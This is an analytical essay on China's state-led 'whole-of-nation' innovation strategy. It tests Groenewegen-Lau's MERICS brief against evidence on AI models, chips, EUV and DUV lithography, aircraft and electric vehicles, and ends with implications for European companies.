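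State support for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, looks more like mobilization. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a companion to the 2024 brief, examines Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018. The lab says it implements the whole-of-nation system. It works with Huawei on a network that links computing centers and combines different kinds of chips, so developers can make better use of scarce hardware. With the help of the lab's computers, Huawei trained its PanGu language models on its own processors. In July 2023 the government also chose six companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, to develop national standards for language models under the Shanghai AI Lab.

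The same study shows that the effort was scattered. By May 2023 Chinese companies and laboratories had produced 79 large models, and more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centers. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist who sits on a national political advisory body, complained that so many competing models had spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams like those that built the atomic bomb, which suggests that Beijing had not already concentrated the country's computing power on a few teams.

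Some Chinese experts think such concentration would be a mistake. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University, whom Naughton and colleagues quote, points out that companies are already very active in AI applications and that the state should protect this initiative. The whole-of-nation system is more useful where companies have no reason to invest or cannot coordinate by themselves, which is truer of AI chips and shared computing networks than of chatbots.

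#### The future industries plan

In January 2024 the government published a plan for future industries, including humanoid robots, quantum computers, brain-computer interfaces, 6G equipment and very large data centers. According to MERICS's *New roadmap for future industries*, it wanted breakthroughs in 100 key technologies by 2025, along with 100 new products, 100 leading companies and 100 standards. The plan calls on key laboratories to develop the technologies and on large companies to form consortia.

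The 2024 brief calls this "the first policy" of the commission, but the sources it cites do not establish that. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the plan with six other bodies, including the science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The MERICS article, which Groenewegen-Lau co-wrote, doesn't mention the commission. The preamble in CSET's *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries* (2024) doesn't mention it either, but refers to the 2022 Party congress and the five-year plan for 2021–25. The commission may have approved or ordered the text, since the science ministry houses the commission's office. Without evidence of that, "a plan by seven agencies" is a safer description.

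#### The plan for 2026–2030

Official support for AI has grown since the 2024 brief. CGTN (2025) reported in December that China had proposed using its national system to mobilize resources for AI, which is close to a direct application of the whole-of-nation idea. The five-year plan for 2026–2030, approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than 50 times (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*). It calls for high-performance AI chips and software, and for research on new model architectures and core algorithms (AI News, *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment*, 2026).

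Even the plan treats AI as one priority among several, alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and energy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* lists quantum communication between the ground and space, brain-computer interfaces, and AI in robots and drones among the plan's future industries. The "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and education, according to the company blog of Tech Jacks Solutions, which is a weak source. Such a program may raise demand for AI across the economy, but it does not direct research money and computing power to a few chosen projects.

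### Is there a shortlist?

Groenewegen-Lau's most contestable claim is that public information does not support the idea that Beijing concentrates the nation's resources on a shortlist of technologies. He says there is no official list of core technologies and no public list of the organizations responsible for them. The science plan for 2021–2035, which should have explained the megaprojects, never appeared. In a 2023 working paper, Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu pieced together a list of about 50 technologies that are either bottlenecks or possible Chinese strengths. Groenewegen-Lau considers that too many, and the fields too broad, for real concentration. He adds that data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear priorities.

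The last reason is the weakest. The brief cites no study for it, and the science ministry no longer publishes the size of individual National Key R&D grants, so analysts can hardly expect to find a pattern in them. The number 50 is also not decisive. China was very poor in 1962 and could afford only a few large programs, but it can now pay for many more. Whether 50 is too many depends on how much money and how many good engineers each field needs, and the brief gives no estimate of either.

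Beijing may also have a secret list of priorities. Naughton and colleagues report that Chinese authorities generally treat details of the whole-of-nation system as classified and have never published an official list of central consortia. The projects the commission approved without announcing are stronger evidence, because they show that at least some priorities are hidden. Cheung leaves open whether the commission is choosing new projects or carrying out an existing list of one to two dozen megaprojects. Liao, a commentator on Chinese policy, reads the new five-year plan as openly stating which industries, technologies and projects will have priority.

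But listing priorities doesn't mean that Beijing concentrates its resources on them. By the 2023 report's figures, the 16 current megaprojects together would receive less than 2 percent of what China spent on research and development in 2020. Secret programs could add to that share, but they don't explain the visible dispersion, such as the dozens of competing models, the computing centers in more than 30 cities, or Zhejiang province's plan to form 50 consortia of its own by 2027.

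Groenewegen-Lau's claim therefore holds as a claim about public evidence, which is how he states it, but it doesn't show that no shortlist exists. The record shows that AI is a high and rising priority, with state help for chips, computing power and some large models, but there is no public sign that Beijing has sacrificed other fields to fund it. Naughton and colleagues argue that this is because Xi wants disruptive discoveries, replacements for foreign components and steady commercial improvements all at once, and has not seriously faced the trade-offs among them.

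## Where does Groenewegen-Lau expect the strategy to work or fail, and has he been right?

In the 2024 brief, Groenewegen-Lau expects the whole-of-nation system to do best where China can emulate an established technology, as it did with atomic bombs, navigation satellites and high-speed rail. He thinks lithography machines may belong in this group. He expects much less from it in fields that depend on private entrepreneurs, especially AI.

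### The gap in the middle of the chain

Groenewegen-Lau pictures innovation as a scale from zero to 100. Inventing something new means going from zero to one, and scaling up means going from one to 100. China does well close to zero, where scientists publish papers and file patents, and close to 100, where factories mass-produce proven products. It struggles around one, where an invention has to become a first reliable product. For the touch sensor, this is the prototype stage.

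He attributes the weakness to the two-layers problem. Chinese companies avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job, especially in strategic sectors. In October 2023, China's legislature reported that many people in research institutions didn't see closing the gap as urgent. Most of China's commercial successes avoided the problem because someone abroad had already taken the difficult step. Chinese internet companies adapted American search engines and online shops, and makers of solar panels, batteries and drones built on foreign ideas and components.

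As evidence, Groenewegen-Lau points out that China's share of the world's top-cited papers and patents has grown without a matching rise in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital cannot explain. He infers that industrial demand has little influence on much of this research. The brief gives no figures, and because of a numbering error in its endnotes, it cites the wrong source. The source that fits the claim is a 2023 study of Chinese patents by Yuen Yuen Ang and colleagues.

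Weak productivity growth is what one would expect if the two-layers problem were serious, but on its own it doesn't show that the problem is the cause. Productivity growth can also slow because banks lend to inefficient state companies or because industries build too many factories, and research may take many years to affect a whole economy.

China's attempt to make its own ballpoint pen tips is a small case that shows the gap more directly. Kennedy (2026) reports in *The Power of Innovation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the government gave producers more than 20 million dollars after Li Keqiang complained in 2015 that China had to import the tips. Two years later, a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the process. But in 2023 imports were still growing, and most Chinese firms in the supply chain still used foreign tips.

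### When emulation fails

The pen tip is also a problem for Groenewegen-Lau's rule, since foreign companies had been making good ones for decades. The C919 airliner is a bigger problem, because he lists it among the successes of the first megaprojects, while Kennedy calls commercial aircraft a failure. COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer, had delivered only 16 C919s by the end of 2024, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. Foreign suppliers provided about 90 percent of the plane's components.

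Kennedy compares four sectors that all had generous state support. He asks whether China succeeded in each, and whether its efforts disrupted the global industry:

| Sector | Outcome | Disruptive? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Success | Yes | About 5 percent of China's passenger car sales in 2019, about 50 percent in 2024 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Success | No | China's share of the world's clinical trials rose from 25 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2023 |
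| Commercial aircraft | Failure | No | 16 C919s delivered by the end of 2024 |
| Advanced semiconductors | Failure | Yes | Reportedly 20–40 percent of the chips on a wafer work at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, against 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC |

According to Kennedy, China does well where the technical barriers are moderate, companies can learn through many small improvements, and a large market rewards mass production. Carmakers sell tens of millions of vehicles a year and can correct mistakes in the next model, whereas aircraft makers sell a few thousand planes at most, and a serious crash could end the program. Cooperation from foreign companies also helps. Western drugmakers work closely with Chinese partners, while the makers of jet engines and advanced chips guard what they know.

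These conditions explain the strategy's record better than whether there was a foreign original to copy. Having an original helps, because engineers then know that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like, but it doesn't give them the experience that comes from thousands of hours of testing turbine blades.

Kennedy's cases give more support to another of Groenewegen-Lau's criticisms. He sees a contradiction in asking the most conservative institutions, such as military organizations, old research laboratories, state-owned companies and public banks, to organize innovation and nurture start-ups. COMAC, for example, hired several hundred foreign aviation experts but gave them very little authority and kept them apart from their Chinese colleagues, according to Kennedy's interviewees.

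In the car industry, Beijing first relied on joint ventures between large state-owned companies and foreign manufacturers, and the Chinese partners came to depend on foreign technology. BYD, Geely and other outsiders entered the industry despite rules meant to keep them out. Officials later accepted them, and Kennedy estimates that the state spent at least $231 billion supporting electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023. So the Chinese state can help entrepreneurs succeed, but in this case it did so by subsidizing a market with many competitors rather than by giving a state-owned company a target and a team.

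Electric vehicles also fit Groenewegen-Lau's argument about scaling up. He argues that Beijing directs industry much better than research, and that a complete manufacturing base has therefore become its main route to self-reliance. In May 2023 Xi said that China should upgrade its low-grade industries instead of pushing them out. In Groenewegen-Lau's view, China's power over its trading partners comes less from unique technology than from producing large volumes quickly and cheaply. Holding on to so much manufacturing is expensive, though. China's debts rose sharply in the process, while manufacturing's share of GDP rose only slightly after falling to 26.3 percent in 2020.

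### The lithography test

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines make most chips, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines and has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, reverse-engineered the company's machines. The team salvaged parts from older ASML equipment and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks.

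The project closely matches the intended design of the whole-of-nation system. The government runs it as part of a chip strategy led by Ding Xuexiang, the director of the commission, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. This complicates the complaint about conservative institutions, because a private company does much of the organizing.

The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. To make one, engineers also have to focus the light with extremely precise mirrors, print accurate patterns and keep the machine running reliably. According to Reuters, the mirrors are the main weakness, because the team cannot get optics like those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The official goal was to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

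By August 2026, the EUV prototype had not produced any chips (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). In October, Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were domestic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts commercialization three to five years away and stresses that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

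In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviews experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, notes that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that a prototype can attract money long before it is useful.

The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for the first working chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as the starting point for estimating when China will produce EUV machines on a commercial scale. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial chips. The Shenzhen team should be faster because it has a finished machine to copy, which is why Groenewegen-Lau is optimistic about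 emulation. But each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

China has made more progress with immersion DUV, the most advanced type of DUV machine. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai began mass-producing these machines in July 2026. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first ones that year. The machines can print 28-nanometer features in one exposure, and chipmakers can reach 7 nanometers by exposing the same layer several times.

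This happened a month after Low and colleagues had suggested the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. Their forecast was about commercial scale, so the news doesn't refute it. James puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, likewise describes a move towards limited commercial use. The new machines also have yet to be shown to work in mass production. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention years before, but that he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

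Groenewegen-Lau's claim, which he hedged with "may", has therefore held up well for DUV, where a state-backed company has got beyond the prototype. It is too early to tell for EUV. The team in Shenzhen has copied enough of ASML's machine to make the light, which is impressive, but his claim depends on whether the team's machine can make chips.

### The AI test

Groenewegen-Lau concluded the brief by saying that the key measure of the whole-of-nation system would be whether it could spur innovation by technology entrepreneurs, which he thought unlikely. Since then, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have released the world's best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are only some months behind the best American ones.

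Chinese AI companies have not fallen far behind, but Groenewegen-Lau did not forecast in the brief that they would. He doubted that state mobilization would produce this kind of success, not that Chinese entrepreneurs could achieve it. DeepSeek counts against him only if the state gave it something important that it could not have got from private investors and the market, such as scarce computing power or a team of researchers from public laboratories.

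There is little public evidence of that. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Moonshot is a start-up that raised money from private investors. The clearest known case of a state laboratory helping to train a large model is Peng Cheng Lab's work with Huawei on PanGu, but PanGu is not one of the models that made Chinese AI famous. Public universities trained many of the engineers, but they would have done so without a whole-of-nation system. Local governments may also have helped in ways that neither they nor the companies have disclosed.

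The state's role is easier to see in AI chips. Kennedy reports that Cambricon, a chip designer, received substantial investment from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national semiconductor fund. Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia employee, got fast-track approval to list its shares in Shanghai. These companies are the best evidence against Groenewegen-Lau, because they are technology start-ups with direct official support. But their success is limited so far. Cambricon's chip is useful for running AI models but not for training them, and all the Chinese designers compete for SMIC's limited production capacity.

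Nvidia still holds over 90 percent of the global market for graphics processors, the chips most developers use to train their models. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. In November 2026, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Private companies have done very well at making models, but the state's heavy spending on chips has not yet freed them from foreign suppliers. Both facts fit Groenewegen-Lau's prediction, though a good domestic training chip would seriously challenge it.

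### Will China's weaknesses last?

Cheung is more impressed by state mobilization than Groenewegen-Lau is. He argues that China is building a system for original innovation alongside its existing one for absorbing foreign technology, and is trying to connect both to industry. If this works, he expects China to be a "formidable global challenger" to American leadership. He agrees with Groenewegen-Lau that China is weak at commercializing research, but thinks the state is more likely to fix this.

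Cheung's best evidence comes from weapons. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed new nuclear missiles, hypersonic anti-ship missiles, laser weapons and large underwater drones. He believes that many of them are in or close to full production, and that the defense industry is moving from advanced imitation to original work. If he is right, mobilization can take new inventions into production, which one wouldn't expect from Groenewegen-Lau's account. But no one can judge from a parade how well the weapons perform. The military is also an unusual customer because it can tell developers what it needs, pay whatever it takes and buy the result, which removes much of the two-layers problem.

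On the civilian side, Cheung cites a 2023 review by Chinese media organizations that found that 14 of the 35 stranglehold technologies listed in 2018 remained, though state-controlled media have a reason to overstate progress. An assessment from the same year forecast that by 2030 China would be among the world's advanced countries in civilian aircraft, robots and high-end machine tools, but would still lag in integrated circuits, industrial software and aircraft engines. Cheung thinks China will need another one to two decades to build a world-class system for original innovation. He also warns that American cuts to research funding could help China catch up sooner.

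Kennedy doubts that time will solve China's problems, because he attributes the country's uneven record to lasting features of its innovation system and of each global industry. Leading foreign companies also keep improving. American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of their sales on research and development, compared with 9.2 percent for Chinese ones, and Kennedy thinks Nvidia may widen its lead even as Chinese designers improve.

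Kennedy's own examples of success weaken the case for this pessimism. He writes that two decades ago nobody would have predicted China's achievements in pharmaceuticals, and that even five years ago its transformation of the car industry looked entirely unlikely. An analyst in 2010 could have listed reasons that seemed lasting for both to fail, including weak patent protection and dependence on foreign partners. Then policy changed, especially by becoming more open to private companies and, in pharmaceuticals, to foreign ones. Kennedy's explanation is convincing for sectors where such a change is hard to imagine, such as airliners. It is less convincing for chips, because export controls have given Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to buy domestic equipment they once avoided.

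### What European partners should expect

In their 2023 report, Groenewegen-Lau and Laha told European laboratories and companies to expect collaboration with China to become more political, more limited and more transactional. The 2024 brief attributes this to Beijing's long-term vision, in which foreign countries are mainly a source of risk or a market for Chinese exports. Foreign companies can still win over local officials in some places and sectors, but Groenewegen-Lau advises Western governments and companies to prepare their own strategies for reducing risk.

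In *The Trade-Offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry*, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter (2025) turn this advice into a theory of how Beijing treats foreign companies. They argue that a company's treatment depends on how strategic its technology is and how far ahead of Chinese competitors it is. The German research ministry funded the report, which draws on surveys, interviews and a December 2024 conference in Berlin.

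Foreign companies travel in "business class" if they have strategic technology that China lacks. Beijing offers them land, tax breaks, better help in patent disputes and full ownership of their Chinese subsidiaries. Once a Chinese competitor is good enough, even if it is not yet equal, officials begin to favor it and the foreign company moves straight to the "cargo hold". Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter say this happened in high-speed rail, telecommunications equipment and electric vehicles. Foreign makers of less strategic goods sit in "economy class". They have fewer privileges, but their place is more secure because they provide jobs and tax revenue.

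The theory fits the aircraft industry, where China keeps buying from Airbus because it has no adequate replacement. It fits pharmaceuticals less well, because Kennedy finds that Western drugmakers still treat Chinese companies as useful partners, even though Beijing regards biomedicine as strategic and those companies are catching up quickly. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter do not count how many foreign companies have lost their privileges, so their theory is best read as a warning about a common pattern.

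Their table lists China's strengths and weaknesses as European companies see them. The strengths include money, government support, many science and engineering graduates, and speed in scaling up and spreading technology. The weaknesses include wasteful resource allocation, poor incentives, bureaucracy, unreliable data and social disillusionment. The table also lists "strategic resource concentration" as a strength, although the 2024 brief found no public sign that Beijing concentrates the nation's resources on a shortlist. The two are compatible if European companies see heavy spending in their own sectors and assume a national plan is behind it.

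Many companies are responding by making their Chinese operations self-sufficient, so that the operations could survive a break between China and the West. In a 2024 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 41 percent of respondents reported some separation between their Chinese operations and headquarters in the previous two years. In another survey, 61 percent were investing more in innovation programs in China and 24 percent less.

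This protects the companies but weakens the case that their business in China benefits Europe. A self-sufficient Chinese branch needs fewer European components and less European research, and it may train competitors that later push the company out. China also restricts exports of its own leading technologies, such as those for electric vehicle batteries, while Europe stays mostly open. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter therefore suggest a bargain in which European governments offer deregulation, cheaper energy and support for strategic industries, and companies give more weight to European interests in their decisions about China.

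ASML will be a good test of the theory. Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that Chinese lithography machines do not yet endanger ASML's dominance. If Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter are right, Beijing will start steering chipmakers towards the domestic machines as soon as those machines are good enough, well before they match ASML's.
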